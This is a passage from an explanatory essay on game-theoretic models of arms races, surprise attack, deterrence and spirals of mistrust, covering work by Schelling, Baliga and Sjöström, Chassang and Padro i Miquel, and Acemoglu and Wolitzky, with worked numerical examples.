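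They will not get there by acting separately. Suppose *h* is 0.5, both baselines are 1%, and a system is available that recognises 60% of attacks and has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm:

| | Value to this side | Value to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has the system | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Only this side has it | 0.983 | 0.976 |
| Only the other side has it | 0.976 | 0.983 |
| Both have it | 0.978 | 0.978 |

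Each side is better off with a warning system whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both have one than when neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Schelling said. But the dilemma is about thresholds, and it arises even though each side prefers peace to a successful surprise attack.

He compared the problem to pollution, a familiar one in economics. A factory that pollutes a river produces too much because other people bear part of the harm. Likewise, a side that guards against surprise does not count the harm that false alarms do to its neighbour. Cooper and John show more generally that when each player's action harms the others, all of them would prefer some common level of action that is lower than in any equilibrium.

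The case for having no warning system holds only under narrow conditions. The first is that *h* is below 1. If *h* is 1.2, a successful surprise is worth more than peace, and two sides without warning systems would attack on purpose. If each side can recognise 30% of attacks, an attempted surprise is worth only 0.84 on average, and peace becomes the better choice. In this case the warning systems keep the peace, although they bring some risk of false alarms.

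The second condition, that the baselines are similar, is demanding. A calm side facing an erratic one has more use for warning, because it is more often the victim than the attacker. With the system in the table, a side with a baseline of 1% would prefer that both sides keep their warning systems once the other's baseline exceeded its own by about two-thirds of a percentage point. If the other's baseline were 11%, the calm side's value would be 0.859 with warning systems on both sides and 0.831 with none. The erratic side would prefer to abolish both systems, but would have to offer the calm side something in return.

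Schelling used the example of two armed watchmen patrolling the same building in the dark. Each may meet a burglar, so neither can stop being ready to shoot. But each ignores the danger that his readiness poses to the other, so both would be safer if they agreed to be a little slower to shoot. Similarly, two countries that fear a third have reason to keep their warning systems, but also to set their thresholds higher than either would choose alone.

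Each side can improve its warning equipment without an agreement, and better equipment allows fewer false alarms for the same reliability. But Schelling warned that some improvements would make false alarms more likely. In the invented example, with *c* kept at 0.3, a sensor whose readings average only 1 during an attack, instead of 2, is so poor that a sensible side almost never acts on it. The threshold is 3.89, and the chance of a false alarm is about 0.005%. Improving the sensor to the original standard makes it worth acting on, and the two sides end up with a 0.85% chance of a false alarm. A much better sensor, with readings that average 4 during an attack, lowers the chance to 0.26%, which is still about fifty times as high as with the poor sensor.

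## Can a tiny chance of a hostile opponent make everyone attack?

Even a side with perfect radar may not know what the other side wants. Schelling tried to build a spiral out of doubts about motives but gave up, because nothing in his series fixed the size of each layer of suspicion. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) solves this problem by giving each side a private cost of arming. The distribution of possible costs then determines the size of every layer. If that distribution meets a certain condition, a tiny chance of meeting a hostile opponent is enough to make every side arm, however peaceful it is.

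### A private cost of arming

Two sides decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Building costs *c*. A side that builds alone also gains μ, the value of being ahead, and a side caught without the weapon loses *d*:

| | The other holds back | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
| **This side holds back** | 0 | −*d* |
| **This side arms** | μ − *c* | −*c* |

Both sides know μ and *d*, but each knows only its own cost, *c*, which includes more than money. A leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons, or who has a constituency to please, has a low *c*, and one who would rather spend the budget on relieving poverty has a high *c*. Since these motives vary from leader to leader, Baliga and Sjöström treat the two sides' costs as independent draws from one distribution. F(*c*) is the share of possible opponents whose cost is below *c*.

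They focus mainly on a small μ and assume that *d* is larger than any possible cost. Baliga and Sjöström's later essay, *The Hobbesian Trap* (2011), describes μ as the motive of greed and *d* as the motive of fear. Schelling's *h* covered both motives, because it measured both what a surprise attack wins and what it loses.

If the other side arms with probability *p*, arming is worth (1 − *p*)μ − *c* and holding back is worth −*pd*. Arming is better when

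*c* < μ + *p*(*d* − μ).

A side with a lower cost meets this test more easily, so each side's best plan is to arm if its cost is below a certain cut-off and otherwise hold back. A side whose cost is below μ arms even when *p* is zero, which makes it a dominant-strategy type, or a hostile type for short. Every other type arms if its chance of facing an armed opponent is above a critical level, (*c* − μ)/(*d* − μ). This level is the counterpart of Schelling's 1 − *h*, but it differs from one type to the next and the opponent cannot see it.

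Baliga and Sjöström suggest that "arm" can also stand for "attack". That reading works only if a side gains little from striking a neighbour who is holding back. When the gain is large, many types are hostile and the game is probably a prisoner's dilemma.

### How the fear spreads

Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *d* is 1.25 and μ is 0.05. One possible opponent in twenty is then hostile. A side with a cost of 0.08 is not hostile, but it faces at least a 5% chance of meeting an armed opponent. At that risk, arming is the better choice for any side whose cost is below 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.11, so this side arms too. The chance of meeting an armed opponent is now at least 11%, which raises the cut-off to 0.18. The next cut-offs are 0.27, 0.37, 0.50, 0.65, 0.82 and 1.04. The last is higher than any possible cost, so everyone arms, even a side with a cost of 1, which would not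 arm if the chance of meeting an armed opponent were below 79%.

In 90% of pairings neither side is hostile, and both could have safely held back if they had known it. Even the hostile types lose. For example, one with a cost of 0.03 gets −0.03 instead of the 0 it would have had if nobody had armed.

Peace is not an equilibrium in this example, because each step of the chain rules out restraint for a further group of types, until every type attacks. Schelling could assume that two sensible sides would settle on peace because it was one of the equilibria in his analysis.

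The chain also has the gradual response that Schelling's first model lacked. Each type still switches from restraint to arming at a single critical chance, but a side that does not know which type it faces sees the probability of arming rise gradually, as with the five-member council. In this example, every extra percentage point of danger from one side adds 1.2 points to the danger from the other. Because the slope of the reaction function is above 1 all the way up, the process does not settle at any intermediate level.

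Making hostile types rarer only lengthens the chain. If one opponent in a thousand is hostile (μ = 0.001), the cut-off passes 1 at the twenty-fifth step instead of the ninth. At one in a million, it takes fifty-six steps. If μ is zero, the chain never starts, and universal restraint is an equilibrium again.

A prediction that changes from peace to a certain arms race because one opponent in a million is hostile deserves some suspicion. Each step in the argument adds another layer of "he thinks I think", and it is hard to believe that any government reasons through fifty-six of them. In the original example, a side that followed the argument for three steps and assumed restraint after that would arm only if its cost of arming was below 0.18. The result is more believable when the chain is short, which requires hostile types to be uncommon but not extremely rare.

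### The multiplier condition

Whether the chain reaches everyone depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition:

F(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*.

The condition means that for any cost *c*, at least a fraction *c*/*d* of possible opponents have lower costs. If it holds, the only equilibrium for any μ above zero is one in which every type arms. If it fails, then for a small enough μ there is also an equilibrium in which some types hold back.

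The proof is short. Suppose the chain stopped at some cut-off *c*\*. A side with exactly that cost would be indifferent between arming and holding back, which means that

*c*\* = (1 − F(*c*\*))μ + F(*c*\*)*d*.

The first term on the right is positive as long as anyone holds back. *c*\* must then be greater than F(*c*\*)*d*, which contradicts the multiplier condition. If the two sides had different cut-offs, the same argument would apply to the lower one. If the condition fails at some cost, a side with that cost would lose more by arming than it expects to lose by staying unarmed while every type with a lower cost arms. If μ is small, that side holds back, and the chain cannot spread to types with higher costs.

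The shape of the distribution therefore matters a great deal. The table compares the even spread with one in which F(*c*) = *c*², so that low costs are rare and high costs common:

| Cost *c* | Share of lower-cost types needed, with *d* = 1.25 | Share if costs are evenly spread | Share if F(*c*) = *c*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 25% |
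| 0.9 | 72% | 90% | 81% |

With the second distribution and μ at 0.05, hostile types make up 0.25% of the total. Fear of them raises the cut-off from 0.05 to about 0.053, where it stops, and just under 0.3% of types arm. Contagion therefore increases the share of types that arm by about a seventh.

Arming spreads to everyone only if enough types have costs just above each cut-off and will arm once the types below them do. In the second distribution, a side with a middling cost can ignore the lower-cost types, even if all of them arm, because it is unlikely to meet one. The small number of hostile types does not explain the difference, since if costs were evenly spread and μ were low enough to make only 0.25% of types hostile, everyone would still arm after twenty-one steps.

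Universal arming is still an equilibrium under the second distribution, and both sides would arm if each came to believe that the other was more than about 61% likely to do so. A larger temptation to arm would also eliminate the peaceful equilibrium. Once μ exceeds 0.25, which makes a little over 6% of types hostile, the chain again leads every type to arm.

### Opponents who would never arm

All of this assumes that *d* exceeds every possible cost, so that even the most peaceable side would arm if it were sure the other side would. This is a strong assumption, because many small states live beside better-armed neighbours without trying to match them. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström drop it for evenly spread costs, and the result changes sharply.

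Lower *d* from 1.25 to 0.95 and leave the rest of the example alone. The 5% of types with costs above 0.95 now hold back whatever happens. Fear still spreads upwards from the hostile types, with cut-offs of 0.05, 0.095, 0.136 and so on. But reassurance spreads downwards from the types who never arm. A side with a cost just below 0.95 would arm only if it was almost certain of facing an armed opponent, and it no longer can be. The cut-off therefore cannot be higher than 0.905, then 0.865, and so on down. The two chains meet at 0.5, so half of all types arm. The general formula, when the highest possible cost is 1, is

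μ / (1 − (*d* − μ)),

which is the multiplier again, with *d* − μ as the slope. If *d* is 0.65, only 12.5% arm.

A chance of meeting an opponent who always holds back can thus affect behaviour as much as a chance of meeting a hostile one. Baliga and Sjöström (2007), in *Unique Equilibria in Conflict Games with Incomplete Information*, give the extreme cases. When types are spread widely enough and none of them always holds back, the only equilibrium is for everyone to be aggressive. If some types always hold back and none are hostile, the only equilibrium is for everyone to hold back.

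The strong effect of *d* fits Jervis's view of vulnerability, which is that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A hunter who will starve if he does not eat today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. States are harder to destroy than people, and a state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its neighbour does.

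### How much must each side not know?

The contagion needs wide uncertainty about costs as well as a few hostile types. Suppose that 5% of possible opponents are hostile, as before, but that all the others have costs between 0.5 and 0.7. The hostile types make arming worthwhile for anyone whose cost is below 0.11, but none of the others has a cost that low, so the chain stops with 5% armed. The others would have reason to arm only if the hostile share reached 37.5%.

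The political scientist Andrew Kydd had already added uncertain motives to the spiral model by using separate types of state. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997), a state is either greedy or interested only in its own security, and it may be trusting or fearful of the other. States first choose whether to build weapons and may then attack. Baliga and Sjöström point out that with separate types like these there is no contagion in their sense, because security seekers have no reason to arm when greedy states are rare enough. The two-type game that Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse behaves in the same way, and war becomes certain only when mistrust is high. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also report that Kydd's later work concluded that tragic spirals between security seekers are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves, but they dispute this for sides that meet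 repeatedly.

Motives probably vary by degrees, which fits Baliga and Sjöström's model better than one with two types. But if very few governments fall in one part of the range, the effect is much like a gap. The outcome depends on how many nearly hostile governments there are for each hostile one, and the theorem cannot settle that. Everyone can also end up attacking without wide uncertainty about motives. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) derives this result from slight misreadings of a fact that affects both sides, such as whether military technology favours attack.

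The chain also depends on each side being uncertain about the other. Suppose one side's cost becomes public while the other's stays private. In the evenly spread example, if the known cost is above 0.11, as it is in 89% of cases, there is an equilibrium in which that side holds back. Its only worry is the 5% chance that the other side is hostile, which is too small to make it arm. The other side can work this out, so it arms only if it is hostile. Universal arming remains possible, however, if both sides expect it.

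A side can easily assume, wrongly, that the other side knows its motives. Baliga and Sjöström quote a 1999 report on South Asia, which said that Indians often maintained that Pakistan understood India had no hostile designs on it, while many Pakistanis thought a major Indian attack could threaten their nation's survival. Announcing good intentions would not obviously help, because even hostile types want the other side to hold back.

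### Does the spiral need irrational players?

Baliga and Sjöström present their result as an alternative to the view that irrationality drives arms races, which they attribute to Jervis. They quote his remark that if the spiral theory is correct, this is partly because "the actors do not understand it or follow its prescriptions". In their model the players understand the spiral perfectly, but this doesn't help them avoid it. In the evenly spread example, a side with a cost of 0.5 that foresaw the whole chain and still held back would lose 1.25 instead of 0.5.

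Kydd similarly showed that unbiased states can have good reason to become more afraid when another state builds up its arms, because greedy states may be more likely to build. Writers on spirals had often blamed psychological bias when a build-up convinced others that a state was aggressive. In Kydd's model, as in Schelling's, war between two security seekers is a danger only if striking first is an advantage.

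But the quotation gives only part of Jervis's view. He wrote "partly", and in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* he described something close to contagion. He wrote that a hunter may fear that a companion does not understand the situation, cannot resist a rabbit, or distrusts some other member of the group. If the hunter voices this suspicion, the others become more likely to expect him to defect and so to defect themselves, which makes it "more rational for him to defect". The first two fears correspond to the hostile types, and the third to the types who arm because of them. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complained that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral. He distinguished spirals in which states knowingly take measures that threaten others from spirals driven by misperception, and argued that the kinds need different solutions.

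Jervis also gave an example of plain misunderstanding. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain built alone, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable expense. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, each would spend a good deal of money and end up roughly where it started. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the case in which neither side built, which is the 0 in Baliga and Sjöström's table.

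No theorem about rational players can rule out mistakes like that, and the two explanations can work together. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that in their game it doesn't matter whether the probability of a bad opponent is accurate or merely what the other side believes, as long as both sides know the figure. The same is true of Baliga and Sjöström's distribution of costs. If prejudice or bad intelligence leads each side to put the chance at 5%, and both know this, careful reasoning will lead both to attack even if no government in the world is hostile.

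## When does a dangerous opponent deter instead of provoke?

A jumpier opponent can make a side more careful. In Schelling's model of two warning systems, a side that lowers its hostility threshold is more likely to attack by mistake but also harder to surprise. The lower threshold can deter the other side if it makes the warning system much more reliable and adds few false alarms.

Suppose *h* is 0.9 and a side recognises half of all attacks. The other side recognises only 20% and has a 1% chance of attacking. The first side should accept a rise of at most 0.033 percentage points in its false-alarm rate to recognise one more attack in every hundred. Now suppose the other side becomes more alert, so that it recognises 60% of attacks and has a 1.5% chance of attacking. The chance of an attack has grown by half, but the limit falls to 0.022 percentage points, and the first side should raise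 its threshold.

When more aggression by one side makes the other want less of it, their choices are strategic substitutes. If one side's reaction function has a slope of 0.5 and the other's has a slope of −0.5, the product is negative, and the multiplier shrinks an initial rise of one percentage point on either side to 0.8. If both slopes are −0.5, the product is positive, and the same initial rise on one side grows to 1.33 points while the other side falls by 0.67 points. So strategic substitutes do not guarantee calm, because one side can become more aggressive as the other gives way.

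In a game with two choices, the sides' choices are complements if a side gains more by attacking an attacker than by attacking a peaceful neighbour. In Schelling's original table these gains are *h* and *h* − 1, so the choices are complements whatever the first-strike advantage. They can be substitutes only if a side that holds back can avoid the fight by giving way, as in chicken, and his table leaves out that payoff.

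### The case for a frightening opponent

Deterrence theorists think that most confrontations between nuclear powers are over something like a city or an ally, so a side that backs down loses something but survives. A more dangerous opponent is then a reason to back down. These theorists think aggression comes from too little fear, so trying to reassure an opponent may only invite a challenge.

Nobody believes a threat to start a nuclear war over a city, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". Instead of threatening to start a war deliberately, a country can take a step after which war might start against the wishes of both sides, through panic, a false alarm or a misunderstanding.

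Suppose a town is worth 1 to an attacker and 3 to its defender, and each would lose 100 in an all-out war. The defender would never choose war to save the town, but it might well accept a 2% risk of war, which is an average loss of 2. The attacker would face the same average loss for a prize worth 1, so it should stop.

Schelling compared this with rocking a boat. If a man threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the companion won't believe him, but rocking the boat so that it might tip over is a believable threat. Schelling also imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that might start a war on any day until the opponent complied. A small daily chance works better than a large one, because even an opponent who gives in needs time to do so. If withdrawal takes a week, a 1% daily risk of war adds up to about 7%, and a 20% daily risk to about 79%.

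Schelling pictured the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom, where either side may slip and drag the other down. A limited war takes both sides a few steps down that slope. This raises the risk of a larger war, so a limited war can deter an enemy even if the defender expects to lose it.

Schelling observed that forces on alert in a crisis are more likely to start a war by mistake, and asked whether this added risk could itself be a deterrent. If Soviet leaders knew that their aggression would make American forces jumpy, they had a reason to avoid it.

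A dangerous opponent deters a country only while that country can reduce the danger by holding back. A Soviet leader deciding whether to blockade Berlin could avoid the risk by leaving Berlin alone. But if he thought American bombers might already be on their way, holding back would not avoid the risk and would only make his losses worse. So a hair trigger can deter the other side from starting a crisis, but encourage a pre-emptive strike once the crisis has begun.

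Schelling's evidence was weak. He thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky, but gave this as an opinion. Great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, which fits the argument, but this could also be because neither side had much wish to attack.

Even in theory, more risk does not always mean more deterrence. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models a defender who first chooses how strong an army to build and later, if challenged, whether to fight. In the model, any conventional war may turn nuclear by accident, and longer wars are more likely to. To deter, the defender must make war unattractive to the challenger and be willing to fight it. Nuclear risk makes war less attractive to the challenger, but it also makes the defender less willing to fight.

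Invented numbers put into Schram's formulas show both effects. Suppose each side loses 1 for each year of fighting and would lose 100 in a nuclear exchange, and evenly matched armies would fight for about three months. If both sides value the territory at 0.8, the defender needs an army with an 80% chance of winning to deter an attack. A nuclear risk of 0.2% for each year of fighting lowers that to 67%. But if both value the territory at only 0.3, the same risk raises the requirement from 70% to 75%, because the defender is now the side that might prefer to give up. Schram leaves out any advantage from a nuclear first strike, so in this model the fear of being struck first cannot raise the nuclear risk.

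### When conflict is cheap and moving first pays

In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) derived both kinds of game from one model. Two sides share a disputed territory, and each decides whether to challenge the other by sending troops forward to take more of it. If only one does, the other may concede or fight, and in a fight the challenger is more likely to win because it moved first. If both do, they must fight, and neither has that advantage. Each side knows its own cost of making a challenge but not the other's.

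When the two sides start out equal, their choices are complements if conflict does little harm and the first-mover advantage is large, and substitutes otherwise. Suppose each side values a share of the territory at the square root of its size, so half is worth 0.71 and the whole is worth 1. If a fight does each side more than 0.21 of harm on this scale, the choices are substitutes however large the first-mover advantage is. If the harm is 0.1, they are complements once moving first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to about 79%.

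When a fight would be very destructive, a side that expects a challenge would rather concede than fight. When a fight would do little damage and the first mover usually wins, waiting means losing almost everything, so the side does better to challenge too. A large first-mover advantage also makes a quiet neighbour a more tempting target, which pushes the choices towards being substitutes. But a side values the land it has more than the same amount of extra land, so the fear of loss outweighs the temptation. If the sides would gamble for the whole prize, as they might over a holy city that they cannot divide, the temptation outweighs the fear and the choices are always substitutes.

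Baliga and Sjöström also found that making conflict more damaging can make it more likely. Greater damage makes each side more reluctant to fight, but it also lets a side that challenges alone extract more from a frightened opponent. At first, the temptation to challenge outweighs the reluctance to fight. Once the opponent would surrender everything, the challenger can extract nothing more, and any further increase in damage only makes both sides more cautious.

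With the same values, suppose that moving first raises the chance of winning to 60% and that the private cost of a challenge is spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.9. A leader with a negative cost enjoys the challenge. The chance of a conflict is 8.5% when a fight costs 0.05, rises to 10.8% at a cost of 0.4, and falls to 8.6% at 0.55. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may help explain why the Cold War, with its enormous cost of conflict, had so many provocations and proxy wars. They recount that Khrushchev told an American visitor that Berlin was not worth a war to the United States. When the visitor asked whether it was worth one to the Soviet Union, Khrushchev said no, "but you are the ones that have to cross a frontier".

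This model doesn't show that nuclear weapons turn every confrontation into chicken, because it assumes that a side that holds back can always avoid fighting by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström say in a footnote that if the players instead feared surprise attacks that led automatically to war, their actions could still be complements even when conflict would bring heavy losses.

Schelling's table shows how. Let war cost each side an extra *k*, whoever starts it. The chance of being attacked at which striking first pays is then

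1 − *h*/(1 + *k*).

If *h* is 0.9, an extra loss from war equal to the whole value of peace raises this critical chance from 10% to 55%. That is a large gain in safety, and it makes both sides slower to start a spiral. But fear of an attack still pushes each side toward striking, because a side that becomes sure enough of an attack should still strike.

### Why almost knowing is not enough

Where fear does provoke, it matters how well the two sides know each other's situation. In the contagion through private costs, a side's own cost told it nothing about its opponent's. Van Damme and Carlsson's theorem is about *global games*, in which both sides observe the same situation with small private errors. A stag hunt with these payoffs, where *x* is the value of peace, shows why it holds:

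| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **This side holds back** | *x* | 0 |
| **This side attacks** | 4 | 2 |

Suppose *x* is 5. If both sides know this, and know that the other knows it, they can keep the peace, since 5 is more than the 4 either could get by a surprise attack.

Suppose that each side has only its own estimate of *x*, which may be up to 0.1 too high or too low, and that before getting this estimate it thought a wide range of values possible, including some below 4. A side whose estimate is below 4 attacks whatever it expects the other to do. A side with an estimate of 4.05 would like peace, but the other's estimate has about a 28% chance of being below 4. Attacking is then worth about 3.4 and holding back about 2.9, so it attacks too. This gives a side with a slightly higher estimate a reason to attack, and so on upwards.

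This stops at the cut-off between attacking and holding back. When one side's estimate is exactly at the cut-off, the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is a 50% chance that the other will attack. Attacking is then worth 3 on average and holding back is worth half of *x*, so the two are equal when *x* is 6.

At a true value of 5, both sides therefore attack and get 2 each, although both have estimates that make peace look clearly better than a successful surprise. Estimates ten times as accurate would not prevent this, because the chain would have more and smaller steps but would still end at 6.

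Game theorists call the surviving outcome *risk-dominant*. In a symmetric game like this one, it is the outcome in which each side makes the choice that does better against an opponent equally likely to make either choice. Peace is the better outcome for any *x* above 4, but it is risk-dominant only when *x* is above 6.

### Greed, fear and the effect of weapons

Chassang and Padro i Miquel used this result to separate two motives for attack. The predatory incentive is what a side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent instead of staying peaceful. The pre-emptive incentive is what it gains by attacking an opponent who is attacking, instead of staying peaceful. In the stag hunt above, with *x* at 5, the predatory incentive is −1 and the pre-emptive incentive is 2. If everyone knows the value of peace exactly, only the predatory incentive matters. If the sides have slightly different estimates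 and are otherwise alike, peace requires the sum of the two incentives to be negative. Here the sum is 1, so they fight.

Weapons affect the two incentives differently. More destructive arms make war worse for the attacker, which weakens the predatory motive. But they may hurt the victim of a surprise even more, which strengthens the pre-emptive one. The numbers below are invented, and each row gives both sides more weapons than the row before:

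| Weapons on both sides | Attack by surprise | Attack together | Suffer surprise | Peace must be worth more than, if its value is known exactly | Peace must be worth more than, if estimates differ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| More | 5 | 2 | −3 | 5 | 10 |
| Enormously destructive | −50 | −51 | −52 | −50 | −49 |

When both sides know the value of peace exactly, every increase in weapons makes peace easier to keep. When they do not, an intermediate level of weapons (the middle row) is the most dangerous. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this result could reconcile the belief that nuclear weapons restrained the superpowers with the belief that semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa. They do not test this explanation against data on either case.

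The last row also depends on the assumption that when both arsenals are very large, it hardly matters who fires first, because both sides are ruined anyway. That is reasonable if each side's weapons can survive an attack. But if a surprise strike could destroy most of them on the ground, being struck first might be far worse than an even exchange, and two sides with large arsenals could be in the position of the middle row.

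Unequal strength can also help deterrence. For peace to hold, each side must prefer peace to launching a surprise attack, and the product of those two margins must exceed the product of the two pre-emptive incentives (how much better each side does in a simultaneous attack than when it is surprised). Suppose two equal sides each get 6 from a surprise attack, 4 from a simultaneous one and 1 from suffering surprise. Peace must then be worth more than 9 to each. If one side is much stronger, with payoffs of 7.5, 7 and 6.5 against the weaker side's 1, 0.2 and 0, peace need only be worth a little over 7.5, because the stronger side has little to fear and the weaker side would gain almost nothing by striking first.

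But if the stronger side could get 10 from a surprise attack, it would attack out of greed. The weaker side therefore needs enough weapons to make itself an unattractive target. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, if a weaker power starts to catch up with a much stronger one that is also more likely to make a challenge, conflict at first becomes more likely. It becomes less likely only after the rising power is strong enough to make the other back down.

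Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, found another case in which the middle is worst, counting the costs of arming and war as well as the frequency of war. When defence is much easier than attack, states can keep the peace with little military spending. When attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be short and small. In between, states must spend heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that happen are longer and more destructive.

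American officials argued that the missile defence system President Bush began to deploy in 2002 avoided these problems because it was purely defensive, but Russia and China condemned it as destabilising. *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) studied what happens when only one of two countries acquires a shield. The shield reduces the harm from a surprise attack, so its owner has less reason to pre-empt. But it also protects the owner from retaliation if the owner attacks first.

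Whether the shield makes peace easier to keep depends on how much weight the countries give to the future. Suppose the shield is worth 1 to its owner in each period of open war and reduces the gain from attacking its owner by surprise by 1, and that without it, suffering a surprise attack is 20 worse than a simultaneous attack. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the shield makes peace easier to keep as long as it saves its owner more than 1.05 in the period of a surprise attack. If each period counts 90% as much, it must save more than about 9.5. The threshold is higher because the shield protects against surprise only once but against retaliation for the whole war. A defensive alliance can avoid this problem if the ally helps only a victim of unprovoked attack, but the ally must be able to tell who struck first.

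### Telling the cases apart

An analyst who advises firmness in a stag hunt, or reassurance in a game of chicken, may bring on the war that the advice was meant to prevent. The following questions help to identify the case:

| Question | Fear tends to restrain if | Fear tends to provoke if |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to a side that waits while the other moves? | It can concede and avoid war | It is already at war, on worse terms |
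| Is an even fight better than taking the first blow? | Hardly, or it is worse | Much better |
| Can a side lower the danger by its own restraint? | Yes, the danger follows from its own actions | No, the other may strike anyway |
| What does greater alertness on the other side change most? | The chance of surprising it | The chance that it attacks by mistake |

If the answers point to provocation, the analyst should also ask whether both sides judge the value of peace from the same public facts or only from private estimates. Peace is harder to keep when they rely on private estimates.

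The questions need separate answers for each side. A country with well-protected missiles may be able to wait when a rival with exposed missiles cannot, so a show of strength that would restrain the first could lead the second to strike. A new weapon can also change the answers. Baliga and Sjöström note that a missile defence good enough to make conflict much less damaging could turn substitutes into complements, so that toughness that had deterred an opponent would begin to provoke it.

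## What happens when the two sides learn about each other from actions they may misread?

Rivals usually meet more than once, so a side that is unsure of its neighbour can watch how it acts. If the neighbour is peaceful, the fear should fade, but this depends on how often peaceful acts look hostile and whether each side knows when the other has misread its actions.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky separate three kinds of doubt that writers on conflict often conflate. *Mistrust* is doubt about what the other side wants or can do. *Misperception* is an imperfect view of what it did. *Misunderstanding* is doubt about what the other side has seen or how much it trusts its opponent. They illustrate misunderstanding with Taiwan. In 2022 the American defence secretary said that US policy on the island had not changed and accused China of altering the status quo, while his Chinese counterpart blamed Taiwanese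 separatists and "outside forces". When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, most Americans thought the trip was consistent with the status quo, while China saw a major escalation. Everyone could see the visit, but a government that thinks its own act was ordinary is likely to mistake the other's response for fresh aggression.

### How much mistrust peace can bear

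In their model a side is either normal, which means that it prefers peace, or bad, which means that it always attacks. As in Schelling's table, peace is worth 1 and a simultaneous attack 0. A normal side gets *g* if it attacks a peaceful opponent and −*l* if it holds back while the other attacks. Let μ be the chance that the opponent is bad. If normal opponents hold back, holding back is worth (1 − μ) − μ*l* and attacking is worth (1 − μ)*g*, so a normal side keeps the peace only if

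μ ≤ (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*).

When *g* and *l* both equal *h*, this is Schelling's limit of 1 − *h*. Letting them differ shows how much fear can lower the limit without greed. If *g* is 0 and *l* is 9, the limit is 10%, the same as Schelling's at *h* = 0.9, even though surprising a peaceful neighbour is now worth no more than open war.

Misreading enters when one side moves first and the other responds to what it thinks it saw. Suppose the second side mistakes a peaceful act for an attack with probability π, but never mistakes an attack for a peaceful act. If it answers in kind, a first mover that attacks can be sure of a fight, so *g* drops out and the limit becomes

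μ ≤ (1 − π(1 + *l*)) / ((1 − π)(1 + *l*)).

When *h* is 0.5 and π is 1%, the first mover can tolerate a 66% chance that its opponent is bad, compared with 50% when both move at once. The advantage of taking turns disappears once the second side misreads more than a third of peaceful acts.

The second side must judge whether an apparent attack is real. If it began with a 20% suspicion and misreads only 1% of peaceful acts as attacks, an apparent attack raises its suspicion to 96%, and it attacks. If it misreads 26% of them, its suspicion rises only to 49%, and it doesn't attack. So the chance that a peaceful act provokes an attack rises with the misreading rate π up to 25%, then drops to zero because, as with the poor sensor in the earlier example, the information is too unreliable to act on.

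### How one misreading becomes a trap

Suppose the same two sides meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that each side cares only about the current round and never changes type. A hostile act does not end the game, so the model suits border raids or ethnic violence better than a disarming nuclear strike.

In this example, *h* is still 0.5, mistrust is 20%, misreading is 1%, and A and B are both normal. A opens peacefully, but B sees an attack. B's suspicion rises to 96%, well above the 66% that a first mover can tolerate, so B opens the second round by attacking. A doesn't know that B misread its first move, so it considers three explanations: B is bad, B misread A, or A has just misread B. Misreadings are so rare that A puts the chance that B is bad at 93%, and it attacks in round three. B learns nothing from this, since a normal A would by now attack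 just as a bad one would. From then on both attack in every round, and neither does anything that could change the other's mind.

If A can see that B has misread its move, however, A knows why B attacks and does not become more suspicious. A goes on opening peacefully, and each time there is a 99% chance that B sees the move correctly. Once B does, it knows A is normal, because a bad side always attacks. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that when misreadings are public, two normal sides always reach lasting peace in the end.

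The trap also requires misreadings to be fairly rare, because a mistaken belief is harder to correct when the observer is usually right. If B misread 20% of peaceful acts, an apparent attack would raise its suspicion only to 56%, just under the first mover's limit of 58% at that error rate. B might hit back at once, but it would open the next round peacefully.

In this version, though, a permanent trap can begin only at the first meeting. If B reads A's opening move correctly, it knows for good that A is normal, and it will keep opening peacefully through any later spell of hostility until A notices. For two normal sides, the chance of a trap equals the chance of misreading the first move, which is 1% here. Halving the chance of a misreading also halves the chance of a trap, which fits Kydd's hopeful conclusion about tragic spirals.

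### Why rarer mistakes may not mean less conflict

The result changes if the two sides forget. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also treat each side as a line of generations, each of which knows only what the other side last appeared to do. A generation that sees an attack cannot tell whether the quarrel began yesterday or long ago. It does know how many rounds there have been in which a misreading could have started one, and the more there have been, the less a quarrel reveals about the other side's motives. After *n* such rounds, its suspicion on seeing an attack is

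μ / (μ + (1 − μ)(1 − (1 − π)ⁿ)).

In the example this is 96% after one round, 93% after two and just under 66% after fourteen. At that point a normal generation risks opening peacefully, whatever it has seen. If the other side reads the move correctly, peace returns until the next mistake starts the cycle again.

Working this out for two normal sides, with *h* at 0.5 and mistrust at 20%, gives:

| Chance of misreading a peaceful act | Rounds from one fresh start to the next | Share of rounds in which somebody attacks |
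|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 9.7% |
| 1% | 14 | 7.2% |
| 0.1% | 134 | 6.5% |
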